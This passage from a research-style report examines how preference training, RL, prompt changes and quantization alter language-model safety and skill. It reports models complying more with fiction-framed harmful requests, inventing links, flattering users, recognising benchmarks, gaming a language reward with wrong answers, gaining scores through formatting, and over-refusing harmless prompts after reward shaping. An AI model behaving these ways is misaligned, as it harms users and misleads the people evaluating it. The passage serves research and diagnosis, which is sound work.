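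The table shows percentages after SFT and then after DPO. General accuracy is an average over 17 sets of questions, mostly on mathematics, science and logic.

| Model | Harmful responses | Harmless prompts answered | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 → 21.7 | 88.8 → 98.8 | 40.4 → 43.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 → 13.2 | 89.6 → 98.0 | 54.1 → 62.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 → 14.3 | 90.0 → 100.0 | 58.8 → 69.8 |
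| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 → 19.7 | 88.4 → 97.6 | 50.7 → 62.3 |

DPO made every model more accurate and more willing to answer both harmless and harmful prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts almost disappeared, which is a benefit. The loss of safety was small for Olmo 3 7B but large for Tulu 3. Tulu 3's developers had found that adding safety data to SFT hardly affected other skills, but the later preference stage could evidently still affect safety.

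Goodfire traced the problem to pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Many of these requests were framed as fiction. For example, a prompt might describe a world without ethics, cast the model as a character in it, and ask for help with something illegal. In one test, a question about illegally modifying a weapon was presented as research for a thriller, and a model that had refused to answer it before DPO tried to answer it afterward.

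The way Ai2 built the dataset may explain how such pairs got in. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes "delta learning", which assumes that the contrast between two responses matters more than the quality of either one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 pairs, the preferred response came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and the remaining 10,000 were longer conversations. In the first group, if the small model refuses a harmful request and the large one complies, the refusal automatically becomes the rejected response. This is only a possible source, because the judged pairs could contain similar mistakes.

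At least one preference dataset besides Dolci has had unwanted effects. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* describes another harmful behaviour that emerged during DPO training of the earlier OLMo 2 models, though nobody had planted it in the data.

### Predicting what a model will learn

Bhalla and colleagues wanted to find such problems before training. Their method examines the preference data through the model that is about to learn from it:

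1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the SFT model's internal activity. This is a second network that describes the activity in terms of about 65,000 features, only a small number of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the wording of a refusal.
2. Group features that tend to be active together. This produced 814 clusters.
3. Run both responses in every pair through the model and record which features are active.
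4. Sort the pairs into 512 topics according to the features in either response, ignoring which response was preferred.
5. For each topic, measure whether a cluster is more active in the preferred responses or in the rejected ones, and compare the result with the rest of the dataset.

The score for one pair is the number of features in a cluster that are active only in the preferred response, minus the number active only in the rejected response, all divided by the size of the cluster. If a refusal cluster has 20 features, with 2 active only in the preferred response and 12 only in the rejected one, the score is (2 − 12)/20 = −0.5. If pairs on one topic average −0.30 and all other pairs average 0.02, the difference is −0.32, and the method predicts that DPO will make refusals rarer on that topic.

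The comparison with other pairs is needed because preferred responses may simply be longer, which would make many features more active in them. The prediction uses reasoning similar to the covariance law, with preferred responses in place of high-scoring ones.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues compared responses from Llama-3.1-8B before and after DPO. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in changes across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9), but only 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. Goodfire's public account, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives only the higher figure. The lower one is more relevant to rare, unexpected changes, because a particular kind of prompt often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs. Both checks used prompts from Dolci, so neither tested how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

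### Two ways to repair the refusals

The simpler fix was to filter the data. The researchers used the SFT model's internal representations to score how strongly each response resembled a refusal. They then removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response's score most exceeded the preferred response's, and repeated DPO on the rest.

The other repair, reward shaping, kept every pair but changed how much each one influenced training. Ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(βd) for each pair. Here d measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one since DPO began, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Bhalla and colleagues minimised

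−log σ(βd + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

instead, where s⁺ and s⁻ are the refusal scores of the preferred and rejected responses and λ is a negative number.

A pair's influence on the model is proportional to σ of minus the expression in the outer brackets. At the start of training, d is 0, so every pair in ordinary DPO has an influence of 0.5. If λ is −2 and the preferred response scores 2 points lower for refusal than the rejected one, the extra term is +4, which reduces the pair's initial influence to 0.018. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the initial influence rises to 0.982, nearly twice that in ordinary DPO.

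The next table compares ordinary DPO, DPO on filtered data and DPO with reward shaping, in that order. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Harmful responses | Harmless prompts answered | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 / 15.6 / 4.0 | 98.8 / 96.0 / 84.4 | 43.4 / 42.9 / 42.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 13.2 / 5.8 / 1.4 | 98.0 / 93.2 / 80.4 | 62.9 / 63.3 / 64.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 14.3 / 5.1 / 3.4 | 100.0 / 97.6 / 96.4 | 69.8 / 68.8 / 68.9 |
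| Tulu 3 70B | 19.7 / 5.0 / 0.3 | 97.6 / 94.0 / 85.6 | 62.3 / 62.2 / 63.1 |

Filtering reduced harmful responses to the SFT level in Llama-3.1-8B and well below it in the other three models, while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. Because the researchers retrained the models without the suspect pairs, the results are good evidence that those pairs caused much of the harm. But the filter removed pairs in which compliance was preferred to refusal whether or not they involved fiction, so the results do not isolate the effect of fictional frames.

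Some of the removed pairs had probably taught the models not to refuse harmless requests. This would explain why the share of harmless prompts the models answered was 2 to 5 percentage points lower after DPO on the filtered data than after ordinary DPO. The share was still higher than before DPO.

Reward shaping reduced harmful responses further but caused more over-refusal. Three of the four models answered fewer harmless prompts than they had after SFT alone, and Olmo 3 7B refused about a fifth of them. Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping because it lets a developer strengthen refusals beyond what a model would learn from the data, but on these figures filtering looks like the better choice for a general assistant. The researchers tried several settings for the two smaller models and reported the best, so those results may be somewhat optimistic.

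Goodfire says its method turns the trade-off between safety and performance into a "Pareto improvement", a gain on one objective without a loss on another. This is roughly true if the only objectives are safety and accuracy, but it is not true relative to ordinary DPO if over-refusal also counts.

### Behaviours that were harder to repair

DPO on Dolci also taught Llama-3.1-8B some narrower habits, and the repairs were much less effective against these. On 100 prompts asking for resources about sensitive topics, the number of broken links rose from 37 after SFT to 412 after DPO. The researchers removed 9,732 pairs whose preferred responses contained links, but the retrained model still produced 354 broken links. Reward shaping did no better. The model may have learned a general habit of making answers look thorough and authoritative, which would lead it to invent links even without direct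 examples.

The model also flattered users more when they asked about physics in confused or pseudo-profound terms. On test prompts containing nonsense equations, the average score for praising the user rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 7. The strongest reward shaping lowered it to 1.80, but this reduction was not statistically significant.

The repairs hardly changed two other behaviors. Given a description of a benchmark with its name removed, the model identified the benchmark 8% of the time after SFT and 25% after DPO, and the best repair reduced this only to 23%. Recognizing benchmarks could make later evaluations less reliable. The model also became more inclined toward an unusual kind of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Filtering the preference data made little difference, perhaps because the SFT data contained many more of these stories.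 DPO may have strengthened a habit the model had already learned.

Goodfire expected flattery to increase generally, but the average across 15 sycophancy tests hardly changed. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, however, reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RL. Training only on the pairs from large and small Qwen models led to more of this behaviour than training only on the judged pairs. The two studies used different models and measures, and an average over many tests can hide a large increase in one kind of flattery.

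An experiment by Bhalla and colleagues shows why narrow repairs are difficult. They tried to reduce one formatting habit at a time (bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules or dashes), but most of their methods also changed the others. The theory behind the repairs treats concepts as independent, but a detector for bold text may actually detect a decorated style, so a repair can have side effects. The researchers also repaired refusals, links and flattery separately, so their results do not show whether a developer could fix all three in the same training run.

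### The planted goblins

Goodfire also ran a test in which it knew the cause of the unwanted behaviour. Alluding to OpenAI's goblins, the researchers rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses to mention goblins and added 13,680 preference pairs that favoured such responses. They changed the SFT data too because DPO, like RL, can hardly teach a habit that the model never shows. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to standard test questions. All four repair methods they tried, including reward shaping and removing individual words from the training signal, greatly reduced the mentions.

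This is better evidence for the repairs than for the search. Goodfire writes that its method could "identify and intervene on" the goblins. But in the paper's experiment, the researchers knew which habit they had planted and built a detector for it from examples written for that purpose. A stronger test would have one team plant a habit and another team look for it without being told what it was. The natural discoveries in Dolci, such as the fish stories, are more convincing evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for.

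Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the method into Silico, a product for developing models, and its public account invites readers to sign up. Ai2 (2026) published its own account in September, which is more cautious about how much the pairs that rewarded harmful compliance explain. It says Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to them. Ai2 accepts the finding about its own data, which makes the diagnosis more credible, but it reports no independent replication.

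Ai2 promotes fully open models, so it has an interest in the story, but its argument for openness is sound in this case. Goodfire could link a change in behaviour to individual preference pairs and test the link by retraining because Ai2 had published the preference data, the training recipes and the models from intermediate stages. Outside researchers cannot do this with a commercial model whose developer releases only the finished version.

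## Gains in one language and losses in another

Some side effects appear only in certain languages, so a developer who tests mainly in English can miss them. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Gnani.AI, an Indian company that develops models for English and Indian ("Indic") languages such as Hindi and Tamil. RL raised the company's model's score on a mathematics test by 36 points but lowered its score on questions about Indic passages by 19.

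The model has 30 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Gnani.AI trained it by SFT on English (64% of the examples) and eight Indic languages (36%), then ran RL twice from the same checkpoint. The run that produced the released model covered mathematics, answers in a fixed data format, office tasks with software tools, and multiple-choice questions. The other produced the Indic branch, a research model that was also trained on instructions in Indic languages.

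### A loss that neither language nor task explains

The released model's largest loss was on XQuAD, a test in which a model answers 1,190 questions with short phrases from a supplied passage. The F1 score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in a reference answer, and both missing and extra words lower it. F1 fell from 36.5 to 17.2 on the Indic version and rose from 67.2 to 78.9 on the English version.

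RL does not seem to have damaged the model's general skill at finding answers in a passage or its overall ability in Indic languages, since the English score rose and most other Indic scores improved. The model gained 21.8 points on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 21.8 on translation from English, and 27.9 F1 points on XorQA, which asks for Indic answers to questions about English passages. The two versions of XQuAD use different worked examples, and the Indic one includes four languages that the SFT data did not cover. But these differences existed before RL as well, so they do not easily explain why the scores moved in opposite directions.

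A companion paper, *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (Raj, Maan and colleagues, 2026), attributes most of the loss to the model switching to English. The model answered 8.7% of the Indic questions in English before RL and 91.7% afterwards. F1 counts matching words, so a correct English answer usually scores zero against a Hindi reference. The fall in F1 is therefore weak evidence of whether the model still understood the passages, though someone who reads only Tamil still can't use an English answer.

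The size of the loss also depends heavily on the testing method. Gnani's public description of the released model lists an F1 of 64.6 on Indic XQuAD, compared with 17.2 in the research papers, and neither paper explains the difference. The description recommends a standing instruction to answer in the language and script of the question. If Gnani used that instruction in its own test, the model may have kept the ability to answer in Indic languages and lost only the tendency to do so unprompted. Scores also varied on instructions built around original Indic texts, where the same model scored 28.7%, 33.1% and 63.9% in three evaluations. Only 5.4% of its answers used the right script in the lowest-scoring evaluation, compared with 54.2% in the highest.

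### Rewards that never required an Indic answer

Raj and colleagues suggest that the model drifted towards English because none of the rewards required an answer in an Indic language. A program that checks a data format accepts English text in the fields, and one that checks office tasks looks for the English names of software commands.

To examine this, they looked at responses the model wrote during RL. In 1,148 groups of responses to the same prompt, some responses used Latin script and others an Indic script. The Latin-script responses earned 0.168 more reward on average (95% confidence interval 0.149 to 0.187). Data-format and office tasks accounted for 95% of this difference, and mathematics for almost none. Under the covariance law, such a difference would make Latin script more common even though no reward measured script.

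A shift like this can also become hard to reverse, because RL cannot reinforce Indic answers that the model has stopped giving. In fresh samples from the model, responses mixed the two scripts for 1.7% of prompts at step 20 of training, 0.9% at step 30 and none at step 40. Gnani.AI released the step-40 version.

The reward difference is only an association, because responses to the same prompt also differed in correctness, length and content. It shrinks to 0.066 when very short answers are included. A better test would be to translate an answer, keeping everything else the same, and score it again, but the researchers have not run it.

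Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* They used SFT to teach Qwen3-4B to reason in six languages, then continued with RL in two ways. When the reward depended only on correctness, the share of responses with reasoning in the requested language fell from 99.4% to 8.7% across the five languages other than English. When the reward also depended on the language of the reasoning, the share was 99.8%. Accuracy was about 60% either way. Before SFT, the model had reasoned in English when given problems in Spanish, French or Arabic, so RL for correctness alone seems to have brought back that earlier behavior.

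Li and colleagues first added the language reward to the correctness reward, but the model learned to get the language reward with wrong answers. They then gave it only for correct answers, and Liu and colleagues had restricted their reward for brevity in the same way. The two RL runs also differed in batch size and maximum response length, and the researchers ran each only once. Those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 91 points. But the study measured the language of the reasoning, whereas Gnani.AI's problem was the language of the final answer.

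### What the Indic branch recovered and lost

For the Indic branch, Gnani.AI returned to the SFT checkpoint and added instructions in Indic languages to the RL tasks. The reward for these was

R = R_task + 0.3 R_language − 0.3 R_repetition,

where R_task is the share of the instructions that the answer follows, R_language is the share of its words in the requested script, and R_repetition measures repeated text. In an earlier attempt, the company had used only Indic prompts, and the model began to answer English prompts in Indic scripts. The final mixture therefore included about 10% English prompts as a safeguard.

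| Test | After SFT | Released model | Indic branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on Indic passages (XQuAD, F1) | 36.5 | 17.2 | 50.4 |
| Instructions based on Indic texts | 40.5 | 33.1 | 60.0 |
| Instructions in Hindi | 52.7 | 50.6 | 72.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 48.7 | 84.8 | 86.8 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 72.9 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| Broad knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 66.7 | 77.3 | 63.3 |
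| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 51.4 | 61.3 | 48.2 |

The Indic branch recovered all the losses on Indic passages and instructions and kept the gain on MATH. But it scored 13.92 points lower than the released model on MMLU-Pro and 13.06 points lower on LiveCodeBench. It lacked the released model's gains on both tests and even scored slightly below the SFT checkpoint. A developer who looked only at averages would have missed these differences, because both models averaged 66.12% across 33 measures. On individual measures, the Indic branch ranged from 27 points better than the released model to 14 points worse.

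The language reward did not fully preserve the use of Indic scripts either. On translated instructions, 84.6% of the Indic branch's output was in the right script, compared with 95.1% after SFT.

Gnani.AI changed the tasks, the rewards, the number of responses per prompt and the way GRPO rescales rewards all at once, so it is unclear which change caused the recovery or the new losses. Raj and colleagues propose testing the added Indic tasks separately from the language and repetition rewards. Training with neither change, each one alone, and both together would also show whether the two interact. For example, the language reward might help only when the training includes enough Indic prompts.

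Some of the Indic branch's losses came from conventions it had learned in training. In the office tasks, the model made one tool call and read the result before making the next. It then scored almost zero on tests that required several calls in one message, where the SFT checkpoint had scored 70% to 80%. When the researchers gave it another turn, it made the missing call in 95 of 96 cases. The same training improved its performance on tasks done one step at a time.

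A much larger experiment shows that losses between languages also occur in models other than Gnani.AI's. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models with up to 8 billion weights on reasoning puzzles, using 11 languages one at a time and then all together. Training in one language usually improved performance in others. But Qwen3-4B, which had already been post-trained as an assistant, lost an average of 21 points on hard mathematics in languages other than the one it trained in, while its score on easy mathematics hardly changed. Training on English prompts avoided most of the loss.

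Training in another language can also damage a model's performance in English. For the Qwen3 assistants, training in Swahili or Telugu caused severe losses on tasks with English content, while training in any of the other nine languages did not. Dobler and colleagues ran each experiment once, with the same settings for every model and no KL penalty, so more careful training might prevent some of these losses.

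### A new reward brought a new loss

In a later round of RL, Gnani.AI replaced the automatic checks with a learned judge, a language model trained to compare and score answers. Most of its training examples came from the company's Indic data, and it outperformed a judge about nine times its size on two standard tests. Unlike the earlier checks, it assessed the whole answer, so it could in principle have penalised a poor answer to a question about an Indic passage.

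After 20 steps of training against the judge, however, the Indic branch's F1 on Indic passages fell from 50.4 to 17.7, despite a KL penalty. Its score on instructions based on Indic texts rose from 60.0 to 64.0 in the same run, so the loss did not reflect a general decline in its Indic-language ability.

Raj and colleagues suspect that the judge preferred fuller answers to short phrases, but they did not measure this. Answers did become much longer, and F1 penalises extra words even when an answer is correct. If the reference has three words and the model gives a 30-word answer that includes them, only a tenth of the answer's words match. F1 is then 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 18 on the test's scale of 0 to 100. But length alone cannot explain the loss, because by this round the test also counted a longer answer as an exact match if it contained the reference phrase, and only 1.9% of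 answers contained it.

The researchers repaired most of the damage with on-policy distillation, which trained the damaged model to match a teacher. The teacher was the Indic branch from before the judge training. After 20 steps, F1 had risen to 47.1, 90% of the way back to the teacher's score. The method needed no reward for answering questions about passages, because the teacher already had that skill.

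However, Gnani.AI tested the repaired model only on Indic XQuAD. Distillation may have removed the benefits of the judge training along with the harm. If so, the company could have achieved much the same result by going back to the earlier checkpoint.

### How much mathematics the model learned

The released model's large gain on MATH may also come more from the form of its answers than from its ability. Final answers on this test are usually put in a box with a formatting command, and answers without a box rarely earned credit. The model boxed its answer on 55.2% of problems before RL and 91.6% afterwards.

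Let b be the share of answers with a box, a the accuracy of those answers and u the accuracy of the rest. Overall accuracy is then

b × a + (1 − b) × u.

| | Answers with a box (b) | Accuracy with a box (a) | Accuracy without a box (u) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 55.2% | 91.1% | 1.5% | 51.0% |
| After RL | 91.6% | 92.6% | 11.4% | 85.8% |

Across all 5,000 problems, accuracy rose by 34.8 points. (The 36.07-point figure averages the scores for seven subject areas.) Boxing more answers contributes (0.916 − 0.552) × 0.911, or about 33 points, which is 95% of the gain. Greater accuracy among boxed answers adds 1.4 points.

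This calculation does not show whether the model had already solved the problems whose answers it left unboxed. It may have left out the box mainly when it was stuck, in which case RL taught it to solve many more problems. At the other extreme, if its unboxed answers were right as often as its boxed ones, its true accuracy rose by less than two points. Grading every answer by its meaning would show how much accuracy rose, but Raj and colleagues have not done this.

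Results on AIME, a much harder test, support the smaller estimate. The SFT checkpoint already solved 72.9% of the AIME 2025 problems, and RL raised this by only 1.5 points. A model with that score should be able to solve far more than half of MATH, so most of the gain on MATH probably came from presentation. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an earlier mathematics experiment. For the first 15 steps of RL, rewarding correct formatting alone improved scores about as much as rewarding correct answers, but then progress stalled. The released Gnani.AI model had trained for only 40 steps.

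The choice of baseline can distort such comparisons even more. The researchers at first compared the released model with the wrong SFT checkpoint, which made its gain on AIME 2025 look like 40 points. Most of the baseline scores matched those of the correct checkpoint, so they found the mistake only by checking which model file the evaluation had used.

### Harmless training data and harmful requests

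The language of training data can also affect safety, even when the data has nothing to do with safety. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, a study led by the University of Oxford. They wrote 1,000 harmless training examples in English with the help of a language model and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small assistants from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on one language at a time. With repeated runs and different settings, the study covered 357 models, including the six originals.

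They tested the models on 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of the training data. Native speakers checked the translations. The next table shows how often the three smallest assistants complied with the English requests before and after training in three of the languages.

| Assistant | Before | English data | Portuguese data | Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
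| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The same examples made Gemma and Llama more willing to comply with harmful requests and Qwen less willing. Qwen's apparent improvement may be a sign of damage, because the model also became less willing to answer harmless prompts.

The same training can make a model comply with more harmful requests in one language and fewer in another. After training on Hindi data, Llama-3.2-1B complied with more harmful requests in English but fewer in Hindi, where its rate fell from 23.0% to 13.7%. Training Gemma-3-4B in languages other than English generally reduced its compliance with harmful requests in English but often sharply increased it in the training language. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. The models usually started with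 lower compliance rates in other languages than in English, which makes large ratios easier to reach. Still, a developer who tested Gemma-3-4B only in English would mostly have seen it become safer.

General ability scores would not have reliably indicated changes in compliance. Hawkins and colleagues compared changes in compliance with changes in scores on a short version of the MMLU knowledge test. Gemma-3-1B tended to become more compliant as its score rose, while Llama-3.2-1B became more compliant as its score fell. For most of the other models, compliance tended to fall while the score rose or stayed about the same.

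The amount of internal change was no better a guide to how behaviour would change. The researchers measured how far training shifted the models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. English data caused the largest shift in five of the six assistants, but often changed their behaviour least. A developer therefore cannot assume that a training change is safe because it causes only a small internal shift.

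These results come from models with at most 4 billion weights, and the main experiments used unusually strong training settings. With gentler settings, Gemma-3-1B complied with 37% to 45% of harmful English requests after training, much less than in the table but still above its original 30%. The researchers also ran a small check on three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, using only English and Hindi data. The Qwen models again became less compliant, and the Llama model became more compliant with English requests. Neither experiment shows how much a large commercial model would change, especially if its developer included safety examples in several languages, as Neuwinger and colleagues did.

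## Changes made for speed after training

A trained model's behaviour can change without further training. The system people use combines the trained weights with a system prompt, settings such as how long the model may reason, and a choice of how precisely to store the weights. Companies often adjust these to make the model faster or cheaper to run. If they do so after safety testing, the results apply to a different system from the one they serve.

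### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The company had not retrained the models, and customers who used them through its API were unaffected.

| Change | In force | Models |
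|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Caching fault that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because, at high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default, and some complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic had foreseen this trade-off but misjudged whether speed or intelligence mattered more to its users.

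The caching fault was an ordinary programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can refer to its reasons for previous edits. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Instead, the program kept deleting it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The error got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test.

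Anthropic added the length limit because Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. It used a line in the system prompt to tell the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to "≤100 words unless the task requires more detail". Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect on a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew it four days after releasing it.

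### Did the length limit interact with other changes?

Anthropic wrote that the limit hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", which suggests that the changes interacted. The published results do not establish this, because removing a line from the complete prompt shows only that line's effect when all the others are present.

As with GPT-4o's feedback reward, the most informative test would be to make this change alone, by adding only the limit to the old prompt. That would be fairly easy to run here, since a new prompt requires no training.

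The weeks of clean tests are also inconclusive, because they covered a narrower set of evaluations. Even a 3% drop is easy to miss. If a model solves about 70% of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 2.9 percentage points. A company that runs many evaluations should expect one to show a drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in two models.

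### Why the causes were hard to separate

The lower effort and the caching fault overlapped for almost two weeks but affected different sessions. A user might have noticed both, one or neither, depending on whether they had switched back to high effort and whether they left sessions idle. Anthropic restored the high-effort default on 7 April, but this could not help users affected by both problems much, because the caching fault lasted another three days. Anthropic then introduced the length limit on the same day as a new model, which gave users another possible explanation for any change. Together, the complaints looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

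Two unrelated experiments also made the caching fault harder to reproduce. One was an internal experiment on message queueing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. This interaction is clearer than the one Anthropic suggested for the prompt, because the fault's effect depended on whether the display change was present. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

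InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent analysis of 6,852 session files. Laurenzo found that Claude Code had become more likely to edit code without studying it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The lower effort and the lost reasoning could both have contributed to these changes. One user's successful workaround is only weak evidence that the length limit did harm, because it targeted five problems at once, though InfoQ treats it as confirmation.

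### New rules for changing prompts

Anthropic announced several changes to how it releases updates. It said it would:

- run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt;
- continue to test the effect of each line by removing it;
- apply changes meant for one model only to that model;
- use a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable;
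- have more employees use the exact public version of Claude Code;
- give its automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code. (With this, Opus 4.7 found the caching fault in a later test, though Opus 4.6 did not.)

These rules should catch more regressions, but removing one line at a time can still miss some. If two lines each make the model too brief, deleting only one may change nothing, because the other has the same effect.

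Simon Willison later asked two members of the Claude Code team how they test the prompt (*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, 2026). He reports that the product now has a separate system prompt for each model and that a designated owner must approve every change. The team also writes evaluations for common complaints, such as the model stopping partway through a job to ask whether it should continue. Cat Wu, one of the two, said "We don't have complete confidence" when asked whether they could be sure that a change to the prompt improved the results.

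The team also removed over 80% of the system prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on coding evaluations, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Some of the old instructions had conflicted with users' requests, for example on whether to write comments in code. A shorter prompt also leaves fewer possible interactions between instructions, since 100 instructions form 4,950 pairs and 20 form only 190. But the length limit had also passed internal evaluations, so the reliability of this result depends on the broader tests that Anthropic has added since.

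### How quantization works

Quantization makes a model smaller and faster by storing its weights less precisely. A weight usually takes up 16 bits of memory. With 4 bits, it can take only 16 different values, so groups of weights share a scale s. The computer stores each weight w as the whole number

q = round(w/s),

and uses s × q in place of the original weight.

Suppose a group contains the weights 0.70, −0.34, 0.12 and 0.03, and the stored numbers must be whole numbers from −7 to 7. To fit the largest weight, the scale must be 0.1. The weights are then stored as 7, −3, 1 and 0, which convert back to 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. The smallest weight is rounded to 0 because the largest one set the spacing.

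*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a model with 501 billion weights that needs 934 gibibytes of storage at 16 bits per weight and about 274 in a mostly 4-bit version. In one test, the smaller version produced six times as much text per processor at the same speed per user.

The rounding errors change the weights slightly, so they can shift any behaviour whose gradient they happen to align with. Quantization methods try to keep a model's outputs or internal activity close to the original, often using a sample of ordinary text. If that sample contains few harmful requests, the method does little to preserve refusals specifically. Quantization can therefore alter the effect of a safety change. For example, new training might raise a model's refusal rate by 20 percentage points at 16 bits but only 5 at 4 bits, and a developer who tested only the 16-bit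 model would miss the difference.

### Refusals lost while quality held

Many developers check the quality of a quantized model first and test its safety later, if at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined this shortcut in 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models from four families. Most used GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, at different levels of precision. Another 11 used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods for reducing weights to 4 bits.

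Kadadekar called a combination a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusals fell by at least 10. Nine combinations met this definition, and their refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, and the other two used GGUF at very low precision.

The most extreme case was the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B. Its refusals fell by 68.18 points, while its BERTScore, which measures how similar in meaning an answer is to a reference answer, rose by 8.49 points. A developer who measured only answer quality would have thought this version better than the original.

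Four milder GGUF formats, with roughly 4 to 8 bits per weight, did much less damage. No model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points in these formats, as judged by another language model. After further safety checks, Kadadekar still rejected one of the six versions in Q4_K_M, the lowest-precision of the four. Q4_K_M uses only slightly more bits than AWQ and GPTQ, so the number of bits alone is unlikely to explain the large losses.

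Differences in software may explain some of them. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in others. If the baselines ran in the GGUF program, as the design suggests, the AWQ and GPTQ comparisons also include any differences in how the programs format prompts. Rounding alone seems unlikely to raise quality by 8 points. Running the 16-bit and 4-bit versions in the same software would isolate the effect of quantization.

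The audit also has a single author, covers no model above the 7-billion-weight class, and relies on automated judges. A second language model relabelled 11,470 responses, agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and changed none of the hidden-danger classifications. The size of the losses is less certain, because the largest change for any GPTQ version was 51 points using the first judge's labels but 68 on the audit's direct measure of refusals.

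### Smaller losses in other tests

An independent study of three assistants with 7 to 8 billion weights found much smaller effects in English. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that AWQ and GPTQ changed the rate of harmful responses by less than 3 points on two English tests. Safety losses were often larger in other languages. GPTQ left Qwen2.5-7B's share of safe responses almost unchanged in English, at 87%, but lowered it from 81.4% to 72.3% in Arabic. Some of that drop could be due to nonsensical responses, which the study counted as neither safe nor unsafe.

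Reflection's much larger model came through quantization almost unchanged. The table shows its results at three levels of precision.

| Version of Beam | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| 8-bit | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| Mostly 4-bit | 88.5% | 82.1% |

Reflection adjusted the 4-bit version using mostly software-engineering sessions, so it took no special care to preserve refusals. But it left some parts of the network at higher precision, which may have helped preserve them. These averages come from a single model and could hide a loss on one kind of request. Still, *Beam Model Technical Report* gives safety results for the 4-bit version that Reflection serves, so its users do not have to assume that the 16-bit results still apply.

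### Compressing a model's working memory

An operator can also weaken refusals without changing any weights. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the key-value cache. This cache takes up a lot of memory in long conversations, so operators often quantize it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested the effect on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights.

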